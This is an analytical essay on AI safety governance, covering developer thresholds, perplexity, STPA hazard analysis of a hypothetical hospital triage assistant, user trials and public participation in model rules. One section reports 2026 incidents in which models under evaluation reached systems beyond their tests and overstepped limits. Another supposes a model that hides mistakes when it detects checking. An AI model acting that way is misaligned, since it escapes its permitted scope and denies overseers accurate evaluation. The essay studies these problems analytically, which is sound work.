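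The Astra decision supports the defenders of standards. If OpenAI had written in 2025 that a model became Critical when it scored 90% on ExploitBench, Astra would have counted as Critical, perhaps because it remembered answers, while an equally dangerous model trained on different text might not have. Because the actual wording was vaguer, OpenAI could discount a perfect score and look for better evidence. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so rules are worth writing for situations that keep recurring. By that reasoning, a hospital that sorts a million messages a year should write down exactly what counts as urgent. New frontier models are few and differ from one another, so a standard suits them better.

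The case against standards is that people can't know in advance what a standard forbids, and that whoever applies it gains a great deal of power. Montana once required daytime drivers only to keep to a "reasonable and prudent" speed. After a patrolman ticketed a man for driving at 85 miles an hour, the state's supreme court struck the provision down in 1998 as too vague, partly because it left each officer to decide what was lawful. The developers' frameworks have the opposite problem, because they leave each developer to decide whether its own system is safe enough.

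British safety law shows that this problem comes more from who judges than from vague wording. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", which is about as vague as "sufficiently minimize". But in a prosecution, a court interprets the phrase, and the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. OpenAI's framework has no equivalent. It provides for outside testing when OpenAI considers this warranted and feasible, and it allows outside experts to advise but not to decide.

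OpenAI now wants shared thresholds for the whole industry. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, argue that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive level of capability. They suggest defining the levels partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and concede that interpreting the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) dates the proposal to 30 November.

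Perplexity looks like the exact measure that the frameworks lack. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If the tokens that actually come next have probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 10 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, but perplexity also depends on how a developer splits text into tokens. Suppose two models each give a certain phrase a probability of 1 in 10,000. If one splits the phrase into two tokens, its perplexity is 100, and if the other splits it into four, its perplexity is 10, although they predicted the phrase equally well.

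Developers could agree to count per letter instead, but other problems would remain. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that values are hard to compare between laboratories and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures also come from the company's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. An exact threshold in these units would define what counts as too far, but for now regulators would have to take the developer's word on whether a model had crossed it.

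## Identifying and diagnosing risks where a system is used

Developers' thresholds mostly apply to models, but harm to patients also depends on how a hospital uses the model. Suppose the hospital's assistant now misses only 10 urgent messages a year, and nurses who reread the "can wait" queue catch 9 of them in time. One patient a year comes to harm. The hospital then cuts its nursing staff. The remaining nurses skim the queue and catch 2, so 8 patients a year come to harm. The supplier hasn't changed the model, so every test of it would give the same result as before.

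Nancy Leveson and Roel Dobbe call safety an emergent property, meaning that it arises from interactions among a system's parts and can't be found by examining the parts one at a time. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes accidents in which no component failed. Software on the Mars Polar Lander had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the legs touched the ground. The sensors gave a false touchdown signal when the legs unfolded, as expected, but the software's requirements didn't include this, so the software shut the engines off 40 metres above the surface. In Washington State, a car-rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device disabled cars on moving ferries, and nobody could drive them ashore.

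The hospital's problem can be called emergent because the nurses' catch rate probably changes when the assistant does, so the harm from a new version can't be worked out by multiplying its misses by the old rate at which nurses failed to catch them. Kroll and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that people who merely back up an automated system become complacent and lose track of what it is doing. Suppose the supplier cuts the assistant's misses from 20 a year to 10. If 990,000 messages a year go into the queue, the nurses would see an urgent one about once in 99,000. If their catch rate then slipped from 95% to 80%, harm would rise from one patient a year to two, even though the assistant had improved.

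The staff cuts were also predictable. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws on the work of Jens Rasmussen, who found that systems tend to drift towards higher risk, especially when organisations are under pressure to save money. Rereading the queue takes thousands of hours and produces nine catches a year, so it looks like waste on a budget. After the cuts, the seven additional injuries happen about seven weeks apart, and each may look like bad luck. Dobbe recommends audits, accident investigations and reporting systems to detect such drift before it causes losses. For example, the hospital could add 20 invented emergencies to the queue each month and count how many are caught, which would reveal a fall from 18 to 4 within weeks.

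### A hazard analysis of the hospital

Leveson's method for finding such dangers in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). An analyst starts from possible losses and works back to the decisions that could cause them, whereas older methods of hazard analysis mostly start from a component that might fail and follow the chain of events from there.

The hospital might list two losses: the death or lasting injury of a patient who got help too late, and the exposure of private records. The analyst then draws a boundary around the parts the designers have some control over. At the hospital, these include the assistant, the queue, the nurses' rota and the contract with the supplier, but not the patients' illnesses or the winter flu.

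The next step is to define the hazards. Leveson and Thomas warn against using the word "unsafe" in the definition, because it is vague and makes the definition circular. A hospital learns nothing from "the message system is in an unsafe state", but its staff can look for "an urgent message has waited more than four hours without a clinician reading it". Inverting that hazard gives a constraint, that a clinician must read every urgent message within four hours. A further constraint applies when this fails, and requires somebody to notice the overdue message and get the patient help.

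The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls whom. Each controller issues control actions to the level below, receives feedback from it, and acts on a process model, its beliefs about what it controls. The managers decide how many nurses reread the queue, the nurses decide which messages to pull out, and the assistant does the initial routing of each message. This diagram alone can expose a flaw. The managers control the rereading, but their only feedback is a monthly report of hours worked, which doesn't include what the nurses caught.

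*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to three AI systems and found that AI complicates the diagram. One was a Dutch system, still being built, to warn doctors that a premature baby may be developing sepsis. The warning is feedback if doctors may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the software controls the doctors, whatever its official role. Similarly, the label "can wait" is meant as a suggestion, but it is practically an order when a nurse has no time to check it.

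The analyst then takes each control action and asks how it could lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways.

| How the action leads to a hazard | The assistant marks a message "see now" | The managers assign nurses to reread the queue |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't happen | The assistant leaves a description of a stroke unmarked | Nobody rereads the queue over a holiday weekend |
| It happens in the wrong circumstances | The assistant marks routine messages when clinicians already have 400 to answer | The managers take the nurses from an overcrowded emergency department |
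| It happens too early, too late or out of order | The assistant marks the message after the last clinician has gone home | Extra nurses start a month after the supplier changes the model |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Not applicable, because marking is a single act | The managers end the rereading after three quiet months |

The circumstances matter because few actions are dangerous in themselves. Braking, for example, is necessary when an aircraft lands but dangerous during a normal take-off. STPA is also a worst-case method, so the analyst may not dismiss the missed stroke by assuming that nurses will catch it. That rule would have been valuable in the hospital, because the protection nurses provided was about to disappear.

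Finally, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain why someone or something might take a dangerous action, or why a correct action might not work. Thomas (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft lander whose leg vibrates and triggers a touchdown signal. The controller wrongly registers that the craft has landed and turns off the thrusters, and the lander crashes. Similarly, the hospital's managers receive no complaints about the queue, wrongly believe that it contains nothing urgent, and cut the rereading, so a description of a stroke goes unread.

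This scenario suggests requiring managers to see the nurses' catch rate before they change the rota. It may also suggest redesigning the system. Suppose the assistant can give each message an uncertainty score, and 8 of its 10 misses are among the 5% of messages with the highest scores. The remaining nurses could read those 49,500 messages carefully instead of skimming all 990,000. If they caught 90% of those 8 misses, harm would fall from 8 patients a year to about 3, with no extra nurses and no change in the model's accuracy.

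Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. Their claim would be more convincing if it didn't come from the people who developed the method. The additional scenarios are also useful only if they matter. STPA gives no probabilities for ranking them, but analysts can rank them by the losses they lead to.

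Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, try to connect this kind of analysis to numbers. The standard expression for risk is a list of accident scenarios *s*, each with a likelihood *f* and consequences *c*. They found no published version with an explicit term for how well the technology, the people and the organisation fit together, so they add one, socio-technical alignment (STA):

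R = STA × {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}

STA is above 0 and at most 2. A value below 1 means a good fit reduces the risk, and a value above 1 means a bad fit increases it. The paper's example is a hydrogen refuelling system in which AI predicts whether leaking gas will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds. Under the standard expression, adding monitors for the AI appears only to reduce risk, even if nobody has trained the operators to use them.

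If the hospital in the example has measured the nurses' catch rate, the likelihood of harm in the standard expression already rises from one patient a year to eight. Multiplying by a poor alignment score would then count the staff cuts twice. Without that measurement, the hospital has little basis for choosing a score. Flehmig and colleagues also don't specify how to combine the technical, human and organisational parts of the score. The variable is more useful as a reminder to examine all three parts than as a quantity to calculate.

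### Abstraction errors and layers of evaluation

Researchers on fairness in machine learning had reached a similar view in a different way. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Andrew Selbst and colleagues criticised programmers' habit of abstraction, or treating software as fully described by its inputs and outputs, and identified five traps that result from it.

The framing trap is to leave out a part of the system that fairness depends on, as a hospital does if it studies the assistant without the nurses. The portability trap is to assume that software built for one setting will work in another, such as a children's hospital. The formalism trap is to treat a contested idea like fairness as if a formula could capture it. The ripple-effect trap is to overlook how the software changes the people around it, such as patients who learn which words get a quick reply.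 The solutionism trap is to forget that the best answer may not be technology; for example, the hospital could hire more receptionists instead.

Dobbe's example of predictive policing shows how the framing trap can make a problem worse over time. Engineers may remove a bias from the software's predictions, but if officers already over-police certain neighbourhoods, they will still make more arrests there. Those arrests can become training data for the software's next version. Engineers can see this feedback loop if they analyse the officers' behaviour as well as the software.

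In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the same concern into a testing scheme with three layers. The capability layer covers what a model and its technical components do in isolation, the human-interaction layer covers what happens when people use the system, and the systemic layer covers its effects on institutions and society. At the hospital, these would correspond to the assistant's miss rate, the nurses' catch rate, and whether patients who write poorly end up with worse care across the region. Most evaluations at the time concerned the capability layer. Randomised trials have since shown how much results at the human-interaction layer can differ from results at the capability layer.

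### Trials of people using models

Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford ran one such trial, which they first reported in a preprint, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the United Kingdom and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use one of three large language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever source they would normally use, such as a search engine.

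When the researchers gave the medical scenarios directly to the models, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Participants left out important symptoms and often failed to pick the right suggestion from those the model offered. Neither standard medical question sets nor tests with simulated patients predicted these failures.

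The trial showed that a model can have the relevant knowledge without the user benefiting from it. A hospital that bought an assistant because of its exam results would miss this problem. However, the participants were acting out written scenarios, and a person with real chest pain may ask better questions. Newer models may also be better at drawing out missing details.

The same gap between a model's knowledge and a user's success can also reduce the risk from a dangerous capability. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus. Between June and August 2025, some participants worked with language models and the internet, and the others with only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of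 tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group, a difference of about one person.

This result is less reassuring than it looks. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, including cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore can't rule out that models slightly hindered people, or that they more than doubled the chance of success. We can also infer little from it about people with training, or about the much stronger models developers have released since. In both trials, tests of the model alone poorly predicted what people did with it.

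### Public services and the choice of losses

Few organisations that use AI seem to analyse it this way. *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector* (2024), by Jeroen Delfos, Dobbe and colleagues, compares the risks that public-sector professionals mentioned in interviews with those that systems theory predicts. The interviewees said little about explicit safety goals and constraints, structures for controlling safety, or the drift towards higher risk. They may not have mentioned everything their organisations do, and the researchers chose a standard they already favoured, so the study is better evidence of how officials think than of how safe their systems are.

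The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows the harm that can result when nobody asks these questions. The authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, and a risk classification system contributed. Many families fell into debt and lost their homes. Dobbe analyses the case using four things a controller must have: a goal that includes safety constraints, the ability to act, the ability to observe the system it controls, and a model of how its actions affect that system. The authorities could act, but they relied on illegitimate data, had no safeguards and had no model of what a false accusation would do to a family.

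Dobbe argues that a proper model would have included the effects of wrong classifications and so led to constraints, such as a real chance to contest an accusation. That is plausible, but the analysts would first have had to count a wrongly accused family as a loss. An authority that cared only about money lost to fraud could have followed every step of STPA and produced a more efficient version of the same system. Rismani and colleagues respond that listing the losses at the start at least makes omissions visible, so that others can object, but this helps only if the people likely to object can see the list.

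### Diagnosing the evaluation incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed incidents in which AI models under evaluation gained access to systems outside the intended tests. Such an incident has several possible causes. The model may have ignored a limit, or someone may have misconfigured the test so that the limit was missing. A contractor may have run the test without the developer's usual precautions, or the developer may have failed to supervise the contractor or monitor the test.

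These explanations are compatible. Suppose one evaluation in 100 has a faulty configuration, and a model goes beyond the test in 30% of the faulty ones. It will then cause 3 incidents per 1,000 evaluations. Halving either rate would halve the number of incidents, so neither the faults nor the model's behavior is the sole cause.

Rismani and colleagues offer a better way to investigate by tracing the loss back through the control structure. In their sepsis example, a doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis after an alert may have misunderstood the alert. But the model may also have been poorly trained, or the people who collected the data may never have learned what the modellers needed. Tracing can also show that two of these problems had to occur together for the loss to happen. For an evaluation incident, investigators would ask what the model's instructions permitted, who had checked the configuration,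 what the contractor believed about it, and who would have received an alarm.

The distinction between model and configuration still matters for predicting the next incident, because correcting a configuration protects only one test, and a model that tends to ignore limits may do so wherever it is used. To separate the two causes, investigators can keep the environment fixed and change the model. OpenAI came close to this when it compared Sol with Astra, as did Anthropic when it compared Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.2. In both comparisons, the newer model overstepped its limits far less often. If both models in each comparison ran under the same conditions, the configuration can't explain the differences, though the newer models' ability to recognise a test may partly explain them.

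A developer that investigates its own incident has a reason to prefer "misconfiguration", which sounds easy to fix, to "the model ignored a limit", which casts doubt on the product. Blaming a contractor is even more convenient. Kroll and colleagues use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a larger system fails. After an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that her conduct was the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to deal with their complacency.

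The board's finding is more credible because Uber didn't write it. Leveson teaches that blame undermines safety because people who fear punishment hide what they know. If applied to a large developer, this principle could become an excuse for holding nobody responsible. Dobbe acknowledges that people sometimes misread system safety in this way. He follows Sidney Dekker, who wants organisations to decide in advance who will judge an incident, how they will judge it, and how someone can appeal. A contractor would have good reason to ask for these terms before running a test.

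### Hazards that nobody imagines

An analyst can record only the hazards that somebody thinks of. Suppose the hospital's patients start asking chatbots to write their messages, and the chatbots make frantic descriptions calm and well organised. The assistant then misses more emergencies. STPA would prompt the analyst to consider misleading information about patients, but someone would still have to think of the chatbots.

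Leveson and Thomas say that their four kinds of dangerous control action are "provably complete". The categories may be complete, but analysts can still miss actions that belong in them. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal procedure for analysts who get stuck, including a way to review the scenarios for gaps. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) claims that STPA can reveal risky scenarios that aren't obvious. Such aids make oversights less likely, but they can't show that none remain.

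The lead author of Rismani and colleagues' paper carried out all three of its analyses, and the paper suggests having several analysts work separately and then comparing their lists of hazards. The comparison also allows a rough estimate of how many hazards everyone missed, using a method from ecology for counting fish. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so it probably found about half of all the hazards, which puts the total at about 30. The teams found 25 between them, so about 5 remain. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to miss the same hazards, so it helps to include people with different experience, such as a night nurse or a patient.

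Kroll and colleagues argue that before many disasters, people knew about the hazards but the organisation didn't act. Engineers warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in the cold. Silicon Valley Bank's risk staff ran a test that exposed the bank's vulnerability to rising interest rates, and the risk department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later. If this pattern is typical, a hospital may gain more from giving a worried nurse the power to stop the staff cuts than from a better method of brainstorming hazards.

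The evidence for the pattern is somewhat biased, because investigators of a disaster can nearly always find someone who warned of it, and nobody counts the warnings that no disaster followed. Appointing an official critic isn't a simple remedy. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which devil's advocates had little effect when others saw their dissent as a formality.

### Where the system ends

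Another problem is that an analyst can always widen the system's boundaries. The nurses' catch rate depends on the hospital's budget, which depends on the health ministry, which depends on taxes and elections. Kroll and colleagues include "political-economic forces" in their definition of an AI system. If the system includes everything that affects it, nobody can finish the analysis, and a claim that the system is safe becomes a claim about all of society.

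Under the handbook's rule, the system includes whatever its designers can control, which excludes things like the weather. But what counts as controllable depends on who does the analysis. An analyst who works for the managers may treat the nursing budget as fixed and so leave out the decision that harmed seven more patients a year, while the patients' group would include it. Rismani and colleagues concede that analysts who are free to include social factors are also free to omit them. For general-purpose systems, where a boundary around "use" would be too vague, they draw it around a specific activity, such as producing and publishing a storyboard.

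No rule will identify a single correct boundary, but the hospital can manage without one. It needs to record what it has left out, as the handbook advises, and reconsider any omitted factor that could reverse the verdict by changing on its own. The nursing budget clearly could, and the national tax rate might too, but the hospital can address the tax rate by noting that the verdict holds only while the number of nurses stays the same.

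### Dangers that travel with the model

The most serious objection is that some dangers may be present wherever the model is used. A model that hides its mistakes when it detects that it is being checked would be a problem in a hospital, a bank or a laboratory. A thousand hospitals could each do a careful local analysis and still fail together if they all used that model.

In his 2025 critique of the International AI Safety Report, Dobbe argues that only a whole system can be safe. He thinks filters and further training may make a model more reliable but can't by themselves establish safety. The report found that technical risk assessments often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world. This didn't surprise Dobbe, because technical measures usually aren't meant to address the context of use. He thinks system safety deserves wider attention; the report mentions it, but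 not in the executive summary.

Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron because of what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Software lacks the physical limits that constrain what engineers can build with steel, so people make it more complex than they can understand. A model that can do almost anything and that nobody can inspect is the extreme case. Dobbe recommends simpler models for many safety-critical uses.

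These two conclusions don't fit together easily. If only whole systems can be safe or unsafe, a general-purpose model in isolation is neither. Dobbe can avoid the contradiction by saying that an inscrutable model makes it harder to build a safe system around it. That is reasonable, but inscrutability is a property of the model, and it matters in many settings. Similarly, whether a toxic drug harms a patient depends on the dose, the prescription and the pharmacist, but it would be foolish for every hospital to measure the drug's toxicity again.

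Kroll and colleagues go further than Dobbe and reject questions that treat risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, because they think such questions distract from real systems. Their theory doesn't require them to reject these questions. An STPA analyst can treat a model as a controller with beliefs and actions of its own, and some researchers have begun to apply the method to the risk that people lose control of advanced AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives the constraint that safeguards and oversight must "match or exceed the actual capabilities and autonomy level" of the model at all times.

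That is a constraint on the whole system, but checking whether a system satisfies it requires measuring what the model can do, so testing the model remains part of the analysis. The constraint also falls short of the handbook's standard for hazards. It doesn't describe an observable state, and how much oversight "matches" a given capability is almost as vague as how much is safe.

STPA needs some adaptation for this work. According to *RL-STPA* (2026), STPA's steps map clearly onto engineered components but need reinterpreting for software that has learned its behaviour by trial and error. Rismani and colleagues add a kind of loss scenario in which a model's abilities outgrow the safeguards after retraining, an update or wider use. They believe their diagrams would also help with AI agents by showing where people lack control, but none of their three cases involved an agent. A diagram can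 show that managers depend on a model's own reports about its work, but not whether those reports are honest.

The hospital sees only 10 misses a year, far too few to tell whether the model behaves differently when someone is checking. The supplier can run thousands of tests for this, but it doesn't know that the hospital has cut its nurses. Their contract could require the supplier to report any such difference in behaviour and every change to the model, and require the hospital to report its catch rate and every change to the rota.

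## Settling what counts as safe with the people affected

A contract can keep the hospital and its supplier informed of each other's changes, but patients are not party to it. A hazard analysis can also leave patients out if nobody asks them which losses to list. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe and colleagues propose that developers settle such questions with stakeholders, meaning everyone involved in a system or affected by it, including people who never use it.

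### What more data can't settle

The proposal depends on the distinction between normative uncertainty, which a system might resolve by learning more, and normative indeterminacy, which somebody has to settle. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether patients would accept slower replies to routine questions in return for fewer missed emergencies. A survey finds that 70% would, which reduces the hospital's uncertainty about what patients prefer. But the 30% who object are mostly people with chronic illnesses, who send most of the routine questions and so would wait the most. A larger survey would measure the size of the majority more precisely, but somebody would still have to decide whether the majority may impose those waits on them.

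The assistant can't learn the right answer by watching patients, and the hospital has no agreed way to find it. Dobbe and colleagues' argument requires only these two points. It is therefore compatible with the view, which a philosopher who believes in objective moral facts may hold, that a right answer already exists and the hospital is merely uncertain about it.

Dobbe and colleagues came to the distinction gradually. Their 2019 draft used "normative uncertainty" for the whole problem and included the phrase in its subtitle. The published 2021 version uses the term only for what a system could in principle learn. The new wording is better, because people who are told they face uncertainty naturally ask for more data.

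Indeterminacy leads to hard choices, in which the options are on a par. Dobbe and colleagues expect these choices to arise when developers specify a system, choose its features, optimise it and integrate it into its setting. Developers cycle through these stages and may have to reopen any of them. Along the way, they make commitments to stakeholders about how the system should operate.

### Four practices and their dilemmas

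Specification means deciding what the system is for, whom it serves and who administers it. Developers face a dilemma between including enough perspectives to reach a legitimate agreement and resolving them into requirements that somebody can build. The hospital might start with its managers, clinicians, nurses, receptionists and the patients' group. It might then add patients who write in a second language, people without smartphones, carers who write for a parent, the ambulance service and local pharmacists. Each new group may name a loss that the others overlooked, but going from five groups to ten raises the number of pairs that could disagree from 10 to 45.

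Dobbe and colleagues suggest resolving in advance whatever would prevent the system from operating successfully, and letting stakeholders judge the rest as they use the system. The hospital would have to agree on what "urgent" means before launch, but not on the wording of its automatic replies. The rule helps less in a real conflict, because people disagree about what counts as success. If most of the assistant's misses fall on patients who write in a second language, the managers may still think it works well, but those patients will disagree.

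The choice of features determines what information the model can use. A model is underfeaturized if it leaves out something people might want to argue about, and misfeaturized if it represents something in a way that distorts it or rules out objections. If the assistant is given only a patient's message, it can't take into account that the person who feels "a bit breathless today" has heart failure. If it is also given her medical record, it may learn that people who miss appointments rarely need urgent care. A woman who misses appointments because she can't get time off work would then wait longer, and she couldn't dispute the inference because she wouldn't see it.

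Developers should also exclude some features that work well technically but don't belong in the setting. For example, patients might not want the assistant to read their psychiatric history. If using it would cut the misses from 20 a year to 17, leaving it out would mean three more misses a year, and the patients missed might not be the ones whose privacy is protected. Dobbe and colleagues are right that this can't be decided on accuracy alone, but the people deliberating should know the figure. If they still can't agree, not building the system remains an option under the framework.

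Optimisation raises the dilemma between verification and validation. Engineers usually say that verification means checking whether they built the system right, and validation means checking whether they built the right system. Dobbe and colleagues swap these definitions in both the draft and the published paper, and they list users' needs under verification. But the main questions they ask about each are the standard ones.

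Clinicians have to divide their time between verification and validation. Suppose they can spare 100 hours. At a minute a message, they could label 6,000 old messages, find about 60 urgent ones and check the assistant against its specification. Or they could spend half an hour with each of 200 patients whom the assistant told to wait, and ask how the wait affected them. They might learn of errors that aren't covered by the specification, such as a weekend of avoidable pain. Somebody then has to decide how much such a weekend matters compared with a missed stroke or a needless trip to hospital, because retuning the assistant to reduce one kind of error may increase another.

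For integration, Dobbe and colleagues borrow the terms "exit" and "voice" from the economist Albert Hirschman. People have exit if they can stop using a system without undue risk, and voice if they can propose changes and have them seriously considered. A patient who doesn't want software to sort her messages might ask for a person to read them instead. If staff did this for 5% of patients' messages, they would have to read 50,000 more messages a year, which would take about 830 hours at a minute each. Unless the hospital pays for those hours, her messages will wait in a slower queue and the right to opt out will do her little good.

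Patients also need a way to object to a decision about their own message and to the rule behind it. But people can't object to a system, or leave it, if they don't know about it. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that people are often unaware that AI affects them. Hirschman also warned that easy exit can weaken voice, since the people most likely to complain may leave first. If the most confident patients all asked for a human to read their messages, the assistant would sort only the messages of those least likely to complain about it.

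### A dispute over facial recognition

The 2019 draft applied an early form of the scheme to a real dispute. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition, an Amazon service that can recognise faces, to compare photos of members of Congress with publicly available arrest photos. The service wrongly matched some members, 40% of whom were people of colour. The ACLU concluded that Rekognition was unsafe for uses such as policing. Amazon replied that the ACLU had produced many false matches by setting the confidence threshold lower than Amazon recommended for such a serious task.

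Dobbe and colleagues point out that Amazon and the ACLU had different kinds of protection in mind. Amazon judged the service by its agreements with paying customers, who could adjust the threshold and check doubtful matches, while the ACLU judged it by what is owed to the public, including people misidentified by the police, who have made no such agreement. How often the service makes mistakes at each threshold, and for which groups, is a factual question that the ACLU could have helped answer by describing its data more fully. But error rates cannot establish whether a company may rely on its customers to choose a safe setting. Dobbe and colleagues conclude that either one definition of protection must take priority or an outside standard must govern each stage of development.

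A passer-by cannot avoid a police camera and has little say in how the police use it. In this case, the objection came from an organisation that Amazon had not invited to comment.

### Dissent and the goal of deliberation

Dobbe and colleagues take their account of dissent from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who treats democratic decisions as experiments. On this view, dissent gives decision-makers feedback that a policy isn't working and needs changing. Dobbe and colleagues add that dissent falls outside the range of earlier inputs and challenges the basis of earlier agreement.

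Suppose a man writes on a Friday that he has run out of antidepressants. The hospital's rule doesn't count his message as urgent, because he needs a prescription renewed rather than a clinician's attention that day. Following the rule, the assistant marks the message "can wait". He spends the weekend in withdrawal and complains. If the hospital treats his complaint as an error report, it will find that the assistant made no error. His complaint is about the rule, and no test that scores the assistant against that rule could have revealed the problem.

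Dissent is more useful for finding problems than for measuring them. Suppose the assistant misses 100 patients in each of two groups, and the first group complains about one miss in 10 but the second about one in 50. The hospital then receives 10 complaints from the first group and 2 from the second. It should read every complaint, but it shouldn't use the number of complaints to set its priorities.

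The published paper ends by calling deliberation "the goal of AI Safety, not just the procedure by which it is ensured". The draft left out "just". Dobbe and colleagues argue that no standard can be final, because people will keep disagreeing about values and AI systems change the practices people use to judge those systems. A developer who closes the discussion takes away people's power to work out what they value.

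The obvious objection to the slogan, however, if it is read literally, is that agreement doesn't make a system safe. If the hospital's committee approves the assistant because it believes the assistant misses 20 patients a year, and it really misses 200, a unanimous vote doesn't protect the other 180. A well-informed committee can also agree on a bad standard if it excludes the people who would suffer from it. Dobbe and colleagues can answer that deliberation sets the standard, while tests and controls determine whether the system meets it. They also quote Leveson's view that safety depends on enforcing constraints, which discussion alone can't do. This answer is convincing, but it makes deliberation one requirement for safety rather than the goal of safety.

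### Whether participation has changed anything

*Voices in the Loop* (2026) maps 131 projects in which participation was meant to shape the design, deployment or oversight of an AI system, and compares the strength of the evidence behind them.

Participation sometimes changes a design. In one case study in *Participatory AI* (2025), the people consulted about a tool called Wikinsert rejected automation and chose software that would assist them, so the developers avoided building features that nobody wanted. In another, designers changed how a tool for farmers displayed probabilities, but the study had no long-term follow-up, so it can't show whether the farmers were better off. A study of creative work, which included 30 interviews, found places where AI undermined professional norms but didn't lead to a new design.

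Frontline users may also notice dangers that developers miss. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) cites studies in which involving these users improved performance and uncovered risks, though it finds that most participatory efforts are limited in scope. *Which Humans?* (2025) warns that leaving caseworkers, foster children and foster families out of the design of child-welfare software can lead to decisions that make the children less safe.

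Developers seldom ask the people affected to help check their measurements. *When Youth Enter The Chat* (2026) describes a project that brought in young people to validate automated measures of how students talk, because young people's views are especially rare at the validation stage. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) describes similar work with three communities on criteria for judging images, and discusses the tension between participation and scale. Consulting users is harder for the supplier of a general-purpose model, which has millions of users with little in common, than for a hospital with one set of patients.

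*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) observes that workshops often end in a report, which doesn't stop the faults they find from returning in the next version. It proposes a ledger that links people's concerns to tests that developers can run again after every update. After the complaint about antidepressants, for instance, the hospital could change its rule, write 50 messages about interrupted medication and run them through each new version of the assistant. This takes little effort, and the man's complaint would continue to affect how the assistant is tested after the meeting about it.

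### Public input into the rules for models

Some developers have asked the public to help write the rules that models follow. Constitutional AI is a method of training a model on a written set of principles. In 2023 Anthropic helped run Collective Constitutional AI, a project in which members of the public proposed principles and voted on them. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on the standard principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes its performance as equivalent or even superior.

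This is encouraging, but bias on a test is only a proxy for harm to people. The improvement may also come from what the principles said rather than who wrote them, in which case a committee of experts could have achieved the same with similar ones.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that the project offered no formal guarantees and did not use social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. A simple vote can leave out a large minority's choices entirely. Suppose 600 patients support one list of ten principles and 400 support a different list. If the hospital adopts the ten principles with the most votes, all ten come from the majority's list. A proportional rule would take six from the majority's list and four from the minority's, though some of those principles might contradict each other.

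People may also judge a set of principles differently from the individual principles in it. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compared constitutions derived from people's reasons and values with constitutions produced by another method. Participants had little preference between individual principles, but when they judged whole constitutions, they preferred those derived from reasons and values on every dimension. The paper still treats these constitutions as candidates for stakeholders to discuss and ratify.

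OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to change rules already in use. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible responses to sensitive prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of an AI ranker that applied its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. That figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches people's views, because OpenAI had previously trained the ranker on data about human preferences. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

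OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals and, after internal review, adopted some, deferred some and set the rest aside. Public input therefore changed the rules. But OpenAI didn't check the final proposals with the participants, who had judged behaviours in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. The study also measured agreement rather than harm, so it can't show that the new rules made anyone safer.

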